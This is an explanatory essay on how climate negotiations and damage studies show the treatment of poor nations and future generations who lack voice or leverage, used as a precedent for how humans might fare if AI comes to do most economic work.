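# Poor nations and future generations in climate politics as a precedent for humans without power in an AI-run economy

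## The two groups, the climate talks and the question about AI

Climate change does much of its harm to two groups that had little part in causing it. One is people in poor countries, especially small island states and the countries the UN classes as least developed. The other is future generations, who have emitted nothing. Governments have negotiated over climate change since 1991, so there is now a record of more than thirty years of how political and economic institutions treat people who suffer a harm they cannot make anyone stop.

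If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of the work, most humans could end up somewhat like these two groups, exposed to whatever the economy does and with little power to change it. Nobody has yet lived in such an economy, but the climate record gives some basis for judging what might happen.

### Why the harm comes far away and late

Greenhouse gases have roughly the same effect on the climate wherever people emit them, as the economist Stern pointed out in *What is the Economics of Climate Change?* (2006). Exhaust from a car in Ohio warms Niger about as much as exhaust from a car in Niger does. *Frequently Asked Questions*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues for the UN's climate science panel, explains that part of the carbon dioxide (CO2) from human activity stays in the air for centuries to millennia, and that the concentration of CO2 starts to fall only when net emissions get close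 to zero. In 2025 the concentration was 53% above its 1750 level, according to the World Meteorological Organization bulletin covered in Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026).

The benefits of cutting emissions are delayed too. Allan and colleagues compare a scenario in which emissions level off after 2015 and then fall with one in which they keep rising all century. The amount of CO2 in the air differs noticeably between the two after five to ten years. Global temperature takes twenty to thirty years to show a difference, because natural swings in the climate hide it at first, and regional rainfall takes until late in the century. So a government that cuts emissions pays for it now, and most of its ministers will have retired by the time the benefit is visible.

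The planet is warming fastest in the Arctic, but some poor countries, such as those in southern Africa, are already hot and dry and will probably become much hotter and drier. Stern adds that developing countries have low incomes and little room to adjust. A poor farmer can lose the farm to a drought that would take only a season's profit from a rich one. Estimates of the total damage run to trillions of dollars.

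Economists call this kind of cost an externality, meaning that it falls on someone who is not party to the activity causing it. The driver and the oil company both gain from a tank of petrol, while a third person, perhaps in another country or century, bears part of the cost. A government can tax emitters for the damage that each additional tonne does (the economist Arthur Pigou's idea), hand out property rights that people can trade (Ronald Coase's), or regulate. Stern argued that the standard theory behind these remedies assumes a single government, while the climate falls under many. He also listed "weak representation of those most affected (future generations)" as a complication. A remedy needs someone with both the power and a reason to impose it, and the people with the strongest reason often have no part in the decision.

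### Voice and leverage

People can influence a decision through voice or leverage. Voice is a recognised way to state one's interests where a decision is made, such as a vote, a seat in talks or standing in court (the right to bring a case). Leverage is the ability to harm decision-makers' interests or to withhold something they need, such as labour, taxes, trade or military service. Migrant workers who cannot vote have little voice, but they have leverage if their employers would struggle without them. A retired voter has voice but no labour to withhold. The two can overlap, since a bloc of voters large enough to turn a minister out of office has leverage as well as voice.

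Poor nations have a voice in climate politics. Every member of the UN climate convention can send a delegation, and small island states have a reserved seat on the bureau, the committee that helps run the yearly conference. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a negotiating group founded in 1990, put forward a draft treaty with binding emission targets for developed countries before the first conference met. But these countries lack leverage. Small island developing states produce less than 1% of world output, so a trade boycott by all of them together would have little effect. They also emit less than 1% of greenhouse gases, so they can't bargain by offering large cuts, as large emitters can.

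That description does not fit every developing country. China, India and the Gulf oil exporters have plenty of leverage, so "poor nations" here means mainly the least developed countries and the poorer island states. Governments hold the seats in the talks, so a fisherman in a poor country has a voice only if his government listens to him, and membership of a UN body does not guarantee that it will.

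Future generations have neither voice nor leverage. Article 3 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* does mention them, stating that governments should protect the climate "for the benefit of present and future generations of humankind". But being named as a beneficiary in a treaty gives a person no way to complain when its members ignore that clause. Anyone who speaks for the unborn is alive now and has their own interests, and the unborn cannot strike, refuse to pay tax or vote anyone out. Young people alive today, by contrast, can march and go to court, and within a few years they will vote and work.

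### How the climate talks work

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It now has 198 parties, which meet once a year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). COP31 took place in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The two best-known later treaties, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, came out of these meetings.

The Convention divides the world into developed and developing countries, and UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers* sets out the categories. Annex I is made up of the countries that were in the OECD, the club of industrialised economies, in 1992, plus Russia and other former communist states of Europe. Annex II is the same list without the former communist states, and its members must help pay for developing countries to cut emissions and adapt. Nearly everyone else is "non-Annex I" and has no such duty. The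 reasoning is that countries share the responsibility but not equally, and that developed countries should act first. The lists reflect the world of 1992, so Singapore, a member of AOSIS that is now rich, is still classed as developing.

Few countries negotiate alone. UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* lists 16 official negotiating groups, and these are the ones that matter most for the history of poor nations in the talks:

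| Group | Members | Who belongs |
|---|---|---|
| G77 and China | 135 (2014 count) | Most developing countries |
| African Group | 54 | African states |
| Least Developed Countries (LDCs) | 45 | Countries with low incomes and poor health and education, by UN criteria |
| AOSIS | 39 | Small islands and low-lying coastal states |
| Like-Minded Developing Countries | about 24 | Developing countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America |
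| Arab States | 22 | Arab countries, including the Gulf oil exporters |
| Umbrella Group | 11 | The US, Japan, Canada, Australia, the UK and six others |
| BASIC | 4 | Brazil, South Africa, India and China |

The groups overlap. Haiti, for example, is a least developed country and a member of both AOSIS and the G77. The G77 includes Saudi Arabia, which sells oil, and islands that the sea may cover, and it tries to speak for both. The European Union negotiates as its own bloc.

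The parties decide by consensus because they never agreed on a voting rule. According to Depledge (2024) in *Guest post*, the first draft of the rules included a rule 42, of a kind common in UN bodies, that allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, objected. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests advised them, openly passing notes to their delegates during plenary meetings. On financial decisions, donor countries, especially the US and France, wanted consensus, while developing countries wanted a vote. Since the parties could adopt the rules only by consensus, either dispute was enough to block rule 42. Three decades later, the parties still work under draft rules with rule 42 left out, as the UNFCCC (2017) confirms in a guide for the officials who chair meetings.

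Donors had an obvious reason to resist: two thirds of 198 is 132, so a united G77 could have carried a vote on money by itself. It is less clear how much such a vote would have achieved, because a majority cannot collect from a country that refuses to pay or leaves. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the Convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The US sent no official delegation to Antalya, as Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, although governors and members of Congress came on their own. A small island state can also leave, but it would still face the rising sea, and few other countries would notice its absence.

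In practice consensus means that no party states an objection, and the chair decides what counts as one. Depledge gives mixed examples. Six countries stopped the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord in 2009, but a year later in Cancún the chair overruled Bolivia, and in Paris in 2015 the chair passed over Nicaragua's request to speak. Strong countries can be ignored too, as Russia was by the chair in Doha in 2012. AOSIS also has a grievance from COP28 in Dubai in 2023, where the president brought down the gavel on the main decision while the AOSIS delegation was still outside the room.

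Consensus gives poor nations a little leverage, because each party can withhold its agreement and the other parties want it. But a veto can only stop a text. It cannot make another country cut emissions or pay for a sea wall. When talks fail, emissions carry on as before, so the power to block is worth much more to a party that is content with things as they are, such as a country that sells oil, than to one that is going under water. Depledge judges that a very small handful of objections has killed, diluted or postponed countless decisions, though the lack of a voting rule did not prevent the Kyoto and Paris treaties.

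In a recent example, the Turkish and Australian presidency of COP31 proposed a closing statement, the "Antalya pact", without clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected it in the final hours. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They write for Third World Network, which advocates for developing countries, and rely partly on unnamed sources, so their account of motives needs some caution. They describe AOSIS and LDC members on both sides of the dispute: some joined the EU in demanding a reference to a fossil fuel "roadmap", while others told the presidency to leave it out. The vulnerable countries that refused the pact successfully used their veto, but secured no alternative agreement.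 The parties also left a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation funding undecided. They failed to agree on how the UNFCCC should make decisions and carried that item over to next year.

### The inference about AI

The argument from climate politics to AI has four steps:

1. Institutions serve people who have voice or leverage.
2. Groups lacking them have borne climate harm with little redress.
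3. AI could remove most humans' leverage, and perhaps their voice as well.
4. So harm to humans from an AI-run economy could go uncorrected in the same way.

As worded, premise 1 is too weak to support the conclusion. It covers only people with influence, whose interests are served, but the conclusion also requires that the interests of people without influence mostly are not. The premise also leaves open whether voice is enough by itself. If a vote protects people who have no economic power, humans could lose their jobs to AI, keep the vote and be reasonably safe. Statistical studies of groups that gained votes or reserved seats while they had little economic leverage test this most directly. Court cases and public offices for future generations instead test whether one person can speak effectively for another. Experiments and surveys on how people treat those who can never help them in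 return bear on whether concern for others also provides some protection.

Premise 2 covers poor nations, which have had a voice but no leverage, and future generations, which have had neither. The evidence on it includes measurements of who emits and who suffers, the weight that economists' models give to poor and future people, and the long negotiation over "loss and damage", the UN term for climate harm that emission cuts and adaptation have not prevented. That negotiation produced a fund, agreed in 2022, but Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, reported for Third World Network that rich and poor countries at COP31 were still divided over the scale and predictability of the money. The record for future generations is thinner because most of the harm to them has not happened yet.

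Premise 3 is a forecast. Its best-known version is the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which holds that humans lose influence without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. The historical evidence is only indirect. One example is rentier states, which are funded mainly by oil or other resource income and so depend less on taxing their people's work.

Step 4 relies on the two situations being alike in the ways that matter, and there are at least two reasons to doubt that they are. First, climate change might have gone badly whoever its victims were. Citizens of rich countries vote, work and pay taxes, and they suffer from heatwaves and floods too, yet their governments were slow to cut emissions. The more the difficulty of the problem explains this record, the less the victims' lack of power explains it, and the weaker the lesson for AI. Second,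 most people who might lose out to AI are alive now, and many of them still have votes and do work that employers need. They could use both to get protections in place beforehand, which the unborn cannot do and small island states never had the strength to do.

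## Measurements of who emits and who is harmed

According to *Capacity versus responsibility*, the United States has emitted about 400 billion tonnes of CO2 since 1751, China about 200 billion and all of Africa 43 billion. *Global carbon inequality 1990–2019* (2022) attributes 48% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 to the top 10% of people and 12% to the bottom half.

Harm is much harder to measure than emissions, because a country can be poor for many reasons besides the climate. Some researchers have ranked countries by vulnerability, and others have estimated how much income those countries have lost to warming. The main studies of harm across generations count the heatwaves and other climate extremes a person can expect to live through.

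### Emissions and vulnerability

Althor, Watson and Fuller (2016), in *Global mismatch between greenhouse gas emissions and the burden of climate change*, ranked 179 countries by their 2010 emissions and compared this with their vulnerability to climate change. They measured vulnerability with an index from the organisation DARA, which combines 22 indicators of disaster damage and harm to health, habitat and industry, and sorts countries into five categories. They divided the emissions ranking into five bands to match. Twenty countries, including the US, Russia and Australia, were in the highest band for emissions and the lowest for vulnerability. The paper calls them "free riders". Comoros, the Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, São Tomé and Príncipe, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu were "forced riders", in the lowest band for emissions and the highest for vulnerability. Only 28 countries had emissions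 roughly in line with their vulnerability. The paper projects 20 forced riders in 2030.

Emissions and vulnerability correlate at −0.4, a moderate link with plenty of exceptions (−1 would mean that bigger emitters are always less vulnerable). Vulnerability tracks total GDP more closely, at −0.69. Total GDP is also a rough measure of economic leverage, so the most vulnerable countries mostly have little leverage over others. Size explains some of this, since one cyclone can hit a small island's whole economy but only a corner of a large country's. Ranking by total emissions also makes small countries look better. When Althor and colleagues used emissions per person, the UK, China and Brazil no longer counted as free riders, though the overall pattern was similar.

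### How warming changes income

Economists estimate what a country has lost to warming by comparing its economic growth in warmer and cooler years. Marshall Burke and co-authors did this for 165 countries over 50 years and found that in warm years, growth sped up in cool countries and slowed down in hot ones. Growth peaks at an ideal temperature, so warming moves cold countries closer to that temperature and hot countries further above it.

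Diffenbaugh and Burke (2019), in *Global warming has increased global economic inequality*, combined this curve with climate models to estimate how each country would have grown without human-caused warming. Compared with that estimate, GDP per person was 17–31% lower in the poorest four tenths of the distribution, and the ratio between the richest and poorest tenths was 25% larger. Stanford University (2019) gives a loss of 31% for India, whose economy grew over those decades but, on this estimate, by much less than it would have without warming.

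The losses from warming fell mostly on low emitters. The Journalist's Resource reports that 18 countries emitted less than 10 tonnes of CO2 per person in total from 1961 to 2010, and their median loss was 27% of GDP. Of the 19 countries that emitted more than 300 tonnes per person, 14 gained, by a median of 13%. Diffenbaugh and Burke ran more than 20,000 versions of the calculation and were almost certain that tropical countries had lost. The US, China and Japan are near the temperature at which economies grow fastest, so the effect on them was under 10% and could have been a gain or a loss.

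### From American emissions to Indian incomes

None of this shows whose emissions did the damage. Callahan and Mankin (2022), in *National Attribution of Historical Climate Damages*, worked that out for pairs of countries. For the United States and India, the chain has four links:

1. *American emissions to global temperature.* They run a simple climate model with all the world's emissions from 1850 to 2014, then run it again without what the US emitted from 1990 onwards. The difference between the two runs is the warming due to those emissions.
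2. *Global temperature to Indian temperature.* Larger climate models show how much each country warms when the world warms by one degree. The answer is 0.6–0.7°C in the tropics and more than 1.5°C near the poles.
3. *Indian temperature to growth.* They fit the equation g = β₁T + β₂T² + controls, where g is the growth of GDP per person and T is the average temperature where people live. The controls cover rainfall, fixed features such as geography, worldwide shocks and each country's own trend. One more degree changes growth by β₁ + 2β₂T. Because β₂ is negative, this is a gain in cold countries and a loss in hot ones.
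4. *Growth to income.* They apply the corrected growth rates to India's GDP year by year and compare the result with what happened. The damage from the US is the damage from all emissions minus the damage from everyone else's.

American emissions caused losses of around 1–2% of GDP per person across South America, Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. Very small changes in growth can cause losses of this size. For example, a growth penalty that rises steadily from zero in 1990 to a tenth of a percentage point in 2014 leaves income about 1.2% lower at the end. Borenstein and Costley (2022) reported in *Rich nations caused climate harm to poorer ones, study says* that India lost $257 billion over those 25 years, or about $10 billion a year. The US gained $183 billion from its own emissions.

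Every link adds uncertainty, so Callahan and Mankin sampled two million possible values for each pair of countries, according to Dartmouth's *Study Shows Economic Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2022). They counted a loss only if they could distinguish it statistically from no effect. As a result, the method attributes $130 billion of losses to Pakistan and none to Bolivia, although Pakistan emitted only slightly more. The results also depend on the start date, since counting from 1960 instead of 1990 raises the damage attributed to many European countries more than fivefold.

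American emissions also brought gains to colder countries, and these were about as large as the losses. Callahan and Mankin don't subtract the gains from the losses, since Canada's gain doesn't help India. That seems right if the question is who owes what to whom. But it means the headline figure of $1.9 trillion in damage from US emissions is the total loss to the countries harmed, not the net cost to the world.

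In 2025 the same two researchers traced losses from extreme heat to individual companies, a kind of evidence lawyers want for lawsuits. According to Climate Attribution's summary, the losses traced to Chevron were between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion over 1991–2020.

The countries that lost most relative to GDP were the United Arab Emirates, Mauritania, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Mali. Three of these are rich oil exporters, and Saudi Arabia had enough influence to help block a voting rule in the climate talks, so powerlessness can't explain its losses. India and Brazil are among the countries harmed most and also among the five that did the most damage. Under this method, losses depend on heat, and many hot countries also happen to be poor and have little leverage.

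### The dispute over damage estimates

Economists disagree most about how long a hot year lowers output. An economy may catch up afterwards, or it may never make up the lost growth. If warming lowers only the level of output, by 1%, output stays 1% below where it would have been. If warming lowers growth by one percentage point every year, output is about 40% lower after fifty years.

Callahan and Mankin's main estimate assumes that lost growth stays lost, but that a hot year does no further damage later. Burke, Hsiang, Diffenbaugh and colleagues added delayed effects in a paper that *Nature* published in March 2026. The results, in Stanford University's *Study links past emissions to trillions in future economic damages*, are very different for the US from the ones that Borenstein and Costley reported four years earlier:

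| Effect of US emissions since 1990 on | Callahan and Mankin (to 2014) | Burke and colleagues (to 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| India | −$257 billion | −$500 billion |
| Brazil | −$310 billion | −$330 billion |
| The US itself | +$183 billion | nearly −$3 trillion |

India and Brazil lose in both columns, while the US switches from a gain to the largest loss. The periods differ by only six years, far too little to explain the switch. The delayed effects probably explain most of it, although Callahan and Mankin also tried a version with delays and found total damage much like their main estimate. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* cites a similar split in country-by-country estimates by Ricke and colleagues, where some countries benefit from an extra tonne of CO2 under one damage model but every country loses under two others. The claim that poor hot countries lost is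 therefore much safer than the claim that rich cool ones gained.

The 2026 figures strengthen the suspicion that climate change might have gone badly whoever its victims were, since about a third of the damage from American emissions fell on Americans. The UK caused $1.1 trillion of damage and suffered $880 billion, according to BBC Science Focus's *The US is now paying more than any other country* (2026). Poor countries were still hit harder relative to the size of their economies. India lost a sixth as much money as the US, but its economy was only about an eighth as large in 2020.

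The most famous estimate, that climate change would leave world income 19% lower by mid-century, did not hold up. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, published it in *Nature* in April 2024, using data on regions within countries to measure how long the effects of weather last. The institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) describes two problems that outside researchers found. Uzbekistan's figures for 1995–1999 had been converted at the wrong exchange rate, which produced a large false jump in its economy around 2000, and this one country had a disproportionate effect on the global result. The paper had also treated regions as more independent than they are. When one region has a bad year, its neighbours often do too, so data from a thousand regions contain much less information than data from a thousand unrelated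 cases.

The first group of critics noted that the projected loss for 2100, 62% of world GDP, was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. Removing Uzbekistan's data brought it roughly into line with them (Retraction Watch, 2025). After correcting the data, Kotz and colleagues projected a loss of 17% for mid-century, with a likely range of 6–31% instead of the earlier 11–29%. The estimated yearly cost fell from $38 trillion to $32 trillion (Euronews, 2025). *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the three researchers retracted the paper in December 2025, planning to submit a new version. Christof Schötz, who raised the problem of related regions, says the revision still ignores links between distant regions in the same economic zone. He had argued that a proper correction makes the results statistically insignificant.

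EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* describes how the retraction embarrassed a network of central banks that had just built the paper into its climate scenarios. The retraction doesn't show that warming does little economic damage. Solomon Hsiang, one of the retracted paper's critics, also co-authored the 2026 paper that estimates very large damages.

### What survives

Howard and McGartland pooled 38 studies in *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Excluding one retracted study, their central estimate is that 3°C of warming would reduce world GDP by 7%. This average reveals little about losses in poor countries, because most of world GDP is produced elsewhere.

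The finding that poor countries lose most has held up much better than any estimate of total losses. *Climate econometric models indicate solar geoengineering would reduce inter-country income inequality* compared very different models of temperature and growth, and in all of them high warming widened the income gap between countries. In *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies*, the poorest countries lose more than 20% of GDP even when the world cooperates and keeps warming below 2°C. In Kotz and colleagues' revised analysis, the largest losses are also in regions with low incomes and low past emissions, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Several of these studies rely on the same hill-shaped curve relating temperature to growth, so their agreement is a little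 weaker than it looks. But Callahan and Mankin (2022), in *Globally unequal effect of extreme heat on economic growth*, used the hottest few days of each year instead of the yearly average, and estimated losses of 8% of GDP per person per year in the poorest tenth of regions and 3.5% in the richest.

### What income leaves out

GDP does not count deaths. If a drought kills people who earn less than the average, GDP per person can go up. Howard and McGartland point out that one common method for projecting damage omits both sea level rise and deaths from climate change. Burke and colleagues say that their own estimates leave out the loss of species and homelands and give too little weight to sea level rise.

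This matters most for small islands. If the sea covered every small island developing state, world GDP would fall by less than 1%. Althor and colleagues also had to drop ten countries for lack of data, including the Marshall Islands, Nauru and Niue, and think they undercounted forced riders as a result.

### Exposure by year of birth

Studies that compare generations count extreme events, which avoids the argument about income. Thiery and colleagues (2021) compared people born in 2020 with people born in 1960. According to the *New York State Climate Impacts Assessment Chapter 07*, they found that the younger group would live through two to seven times as many extreme events, mostly heatwaves, under the climate pledges of the time.

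In *Global emergence of unprecedented lifetime exposure to climate extremes*, Grant, Vanderkelen and colleagues (2025) asked how many people will face more extremes than almost anyone would have without climate change. They divided the world's land into grid cells and simulated lifetimes in a pre-industrial climate for each. They call a person's exposure unprecedented if it exceeds the exposure in 99.99% of those simulated lifetimes. In Brussels, the threshold is six heatwaves in a lifetime. Someone born there in 1960 can expect three, while someone born in 2020 can expect about 11 if warming reaches 1.5°C by 2100, 18 at 2.5°C and 26 at 3.5°C.

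Worldwide, 16% of people born in 1960 cross the threshold for unprecedented heatwave exposure, whatever happens to emissions now. Among those born in 2020, the share is 52% (62 million people) at 1.5°C of warming and 92% (111 million) at 3.5°C. At 3.5°C, 29% of the 2020 group face unprecedented crop failures and 14% face unprecedented river floods, though these projections are less certain than those for heat. Limiting warming to 1.5°C, instead of the 2.7°C expected under current policies, would spare 613 million people born between 2003 and 2020 from unprecedented heatwave exposure.

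Within a generation, poorer children are also more exposed. At 2.7°C, 95% of the most deprived fifth of children born in 2020 cross the heatwave threshold, against 78% of the least deprived fifth. Cutting warming to 1.5°C helps the better-off group more, probably because many tropical places cross the threshold even then. The threshold doesn't capture differences in severity, so the child in Brussels with 11 heatwaves and the one with 26 each count once. Grant and colleagues also measure exposure rather than suffering, and they leave out air conditioning and other adaptation, which richer families can more easily afford.

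Children born in 2020 are already alive, so these studies cover young people, not future generations in the strict sense. Harm to people not yet born can only be projected. The New York assessment quotes figures showing that heatwaves affected about 15% of the world's land each year around 2020, and that by 2100 the share reaches 22% if warming stops at 1.5°C and 46% under the pledges. Burke and colleagues estimate that emissions from Saudi Aramco's oil between 1988 and 2015 had done $3 trillion of damage by 2020, and that the total could reach $64 trillion by the end of the century if the CO2 stays in the air. The second figure depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce future losses to compare them with present ones. They also estimate that a tonne of CO2 does half of its expected damage in its first 25 years in the air, so removing it after that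 would prevent at most the other half.

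## Why bargaining leaves out the weak and the unborn

When pollution costs its victims more than it earns the polluter, both sides could gain if the victims paid the polluter to stop. Ronald Coase built his article *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) around this idea. If it worked for the climate, India would long ago have paid the United States to cut emissions. No such deal exists, because neither poor countries nor future generations meet the conditions for Coase's argument.

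### Coase's bargain

In the usual modern version of the Coase theorem, rational people will reach an efficient outcome by themselves if property rights are well defined and bargaining costs nothing, no matter who holds the rights at the start (Lü, 2025, *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*).

Kelleher's *Is There a Sacrifice-Free Solution to Climate Change?* (2015) describes two office workers. One smokes five cigarettes a day and would give up the first of them for $4. The other would pay up to $10 for this, so they make a deal. Each further cigarette is harder for the smoker to give up and matters less to the colleague. They stop after three, because the smoker wants $7 for the fourth and the colleague would pay only $5. Giving the colleague a right to clean air would change who pays, since the smoker would have to buy permission, but in theory the smoker would still smoke two cigarettes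 a day.

This assumes that the victim has enough money. Suppose an emitter gains 10 from an activity that costs a victim 30.

| Who holds the right | Victim can pay 30 | Victim can pay only 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emitter may pollute | Victim pays something between 10 and 30, and pollution stops | No deal, and pollution continues |
| Victim may forbid pollution | Emitter offers at most 10, victim refuses, and there is no pollution | The same: no pollution |

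If the victim is rich, the pollution stops under either rule, but if the victim is poor, it stops only when the victim holds the right. When the emitter holds the right, the emitter gains 10 and the poor victim loses 30, so together they are 20 worse off than if the pollution had stopped.

Economists often measure harm by what the victim would pay to avoid it. On that measure the poor victim's harm is only 5, less than the emitter's gain of 10, so the pollution counts as efficient and needs no remedy. Kelleher describes losses left out in this way as harms not "backed by money". If the loss of 30 were future income, the victim could borrow 10 to prevent it and repay the loan from that income, but a bank will not accept a village's continued existence as security.

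### Why poor nations cannot make the deal

Governments have never agreed whether a country has a right to emit or a right to be free of other countries' emissions. In practice, nobody needs Vanuatu's permission to burn coal, so poor nations start in the top row and right-hand column of the table.

*Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) compares a right to pollute with a right to no pollution in a climate-economy model. Both lead to an efficient outcome, but the countries that benefit from emission cuts pay for them under a right to pollute, while polluters pay under a right to no pollution. The second arrangement gives loss and damage payments a basis in economic theory. Lang and colleagues also find that a country's characteristics affect which right it prefers. Countries therefore have to bargain over which right applies before they can bargain over emission cuts, and poor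 nations are no stronger in that earlier bargain.

Some legal scholars think climate treaties should accept this starting point. Posner and Weisbach (2013), in *International Paretianism*, argue that a feasible treaty must leave every state that joins it better off, and that negotiators should stop trying to right past wrongs through it. They acknowledge that this rules out nearly all the major proposals. It also rules out a treaty that ends the pollution in the example, because the emitter loses 10 and the victim can give back at most 5, unless someone else makes up the difference. Posner and Weisbach are probably right that states rarely sign treaties they expect to lose from, but this reflects who has power and does not make the result fair.

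Bargaining is also difficult when there are 198 parties and no court that can force an emitter to keep its side of a deal. Even inside one country with working courts, governments rarely rely on it. According to *Where's Coase?*, no US environmental law uses Coase's approach as its main method. Paying polluters can also encourage more people to pollute. Medema (2016) traces this worry to Stanislaw Wellisz, who suggested in 1964 that people might threaten to start harmful businesses just to be paid not to.

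### Scattered victims

So far the victim has been a single person. If the loss of 30 is instead split among 300 people, each loses 0.1, and they could buy off the emitter for about 0.033 each. But each of them gets the same clean air whether or not they contribute, so each would rather leave it to the others. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) to explain why large groups often fail to act even when their members share an interest and can afford to pursue it. The emitter, with 10 at stake, has good reason to hire a lobbyist.

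Olson thought that small groups are better at securing shared benefits, because one member may gain enough to act alone and members can see who is shirking. Large groups usually need compulsion or a benefit that only paying members receive, such as insurance from a trade union.

Olson's argument fits farmers and fishermen in poor countries better than it fits their governments. Small island states organised early and well through AOSIS, but had little to offer or withhold. The argument also applies to people who are not weak, such as the millions of voters in rich countries who would each gain a little from lower emissions. This gives some support to the suspicion that climate change would have been handled badly whoever its victims were.

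### Passing the cost to later generations

People born in 2150 cannot make an offer to anyone alive today, however rich they turn out to be. Giving them a legal right doesn't help much unless a living person enforces it for them.

In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner develops a theory of why climate policy fails. He starts from the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of climate politics. Every country would prefer that all countries cut emissions rather than none, but each would also rather keep polluting, whatever the others do. Countries can sometimes escape this trap because they also deal with each other on trade and security, and can agree to punish cheats.

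Generations that never meet have a harder version, which Gardiner calls the Pure Intergenerational Problem. Suppose each generation gains 10 by polluting and imposes a cost of 30 on every later one:

| Generation | All pollute | All but this one pollute | None pollute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −20 | −30 | 0 |
| 3 | −50 | −60 | 0 |
| 4 | −80 | −90 | 0 |

Every generation does better by polluting than by stopping alone. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, everyone would still prefer that all of them stopped, but here generation 1 would not, because no earlier generation harms it and it gets +10 when everyone pollutes. Once generation 1 has polluted, generation 2 can't undo the damage and faces the same choice. Generation 4 would pay generation 1 to stop, or punish it for carrying on, but generation 1 will be dead by then. Gardiner calls this the "tyranny of the contemporary"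 in the 2011 version of the theory, which *We Never Had Paris* (2026) restates.

The table is based on the assumptions that generations do not overlap and do not care about each other, and neither is true. Old people depend on the work and taxes of the young, who therefore have some leverage, and most parents care what happens to their children. The damage may also come sooner than Gardiner supposes. If Burke and colleagues are right that a tonne of CO2 does half its damage in 25 years, much of it falls on people already alive.

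Gardiner accepts that overlap between generations complicates the picture but doesn't think it solves the problem. Sea level rise is the best example. *We Never Had Paris* cites tentative projections of a 2–3 metre rise over 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5°C, while Tuvalu may become uninhabitable after a rise of 20–40 centimetres. No living person's self-interest extends 2,000 years. A 20-year-old who bargains hard with a 60-year-old will get a better deal for 20-year-olds, but may still pass the harm on to people not yet born.

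Gardiner also expects leaders to favour "shadow solutions", policies that protect people now in power but that leaders present as a victory for posterity. As the danger gets closer, Gardiner expects these policies to include more emission cuts, though still too few, and adaptation plans for the next few decades. In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, a reply to commentators, Gardiner argues that events could have refuted the theory but that 25 years of weak agreements have supported it. The UN Environment Programme defends the Paris Agreement partly because projected emissions have fallen since 2015. Gardiner answers that the theory predicted some progress.

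If both inaction and modest action fit the theory, emission totals alone can't do much to test it. A better test would be whether governments spend mainly on threats within their own voters' lifetimes. In *We never had Paris*, Schmidtz and Shahar (2026) largely agree with Gardiner about Paris but see its failure as unexceptional, because diplomacy normally fails at problems this hard. If they are right, the failure is weaker evidence that the victims' lack of power was to blame.

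### Could the present cut emissions without a sacrifice?

The philosopher John Broome and the economist Duncan Foley argue that the present can cut emissions without losing by it. In *A World Climate Bank* (2016), they imagine two islands. The wind carries smog from Windward Island to Leeward Island, and blows so hard that the Leeward Islanders can't send payment back. But the Windward Islanders also regularly float gifts down to Leeward. If they cut the smog and keep some of the gifts, they can leave both islands better off.

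Present people also leave future generations roads, cities, machines and unused natural resources. Suppose they give up the 10 they gain from polluting and leave less capital behind, which lets them consume an extra 12. If that capital would have grown to 20 by the time later people inherited it, those people lose 20 but avoid harm of 30. The present gains 2 and the future gains 10. If the capital would have grown to more than 30, the exchange would leave later people worse off, which is one reason economists argue so much about discount rates.

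Broome and Foley propose to do this with debt:

1. A World Climate Bank sells bonds that last for up to 300 years, paying the interest from carbon taxes or a share of national revenues.
2. The bonds attract money that investors would otherwise have put into ordinary projects. Interest rates rise, and the least profitable of those projects don't go ahead.
3. The bank spends the money on wind farms, insulation and other ways of reducing emissions. It also compensates people for higher energy prices, and fossil fuel owners for what their reserves are really worth.
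4. Later people inherit fewer roads and a cooler climate.

The bonds move resources to the present by reducing investment. They do not literally borrow from the future, since future taxpayers will repay future bondholders. If present people cared nothing for their successors, Broome and Foley would use pensions instead. The middle generation would pay larger pensions to the old and later collect larger pensions from the young.

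If this plan works, Gardiner's table leaves out an option that every generation would prefer. That is a serious challenge to his argument, and the plan suits politicians who will not ask voters for a sacrifice. But the present generation controls both how much it pollutes and how much it leaves to later ones. If it were wholly selfish, it could run down the capital and go on polluting, so the deal offers it nothing that it couldn't take anyway. The plan needs people who care about the future enough to leave it something but not enough to give up consumption, which may well describe most people. Future people also cannot check that a government which borrows for the climate spends the money on it, and they could inherit both the debt and a hotter climate. Lawlor argues that the proposal rests on doubtful assumptions and could harm both present and future generations.

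The island analogy also leaves out differences among heirs. Rich countries own most of the capital and will leave most of it to their own descendants, while much of the benefit of a cooler climate will go to people in hot, poor countries. A Norwegian born in 2100 could lose some inheritance and gain little from the cooler climate, unless the bank also arranged payments between countries. Avoiding sacrifice by anyone is therefore harder than making the future as a whole better off.

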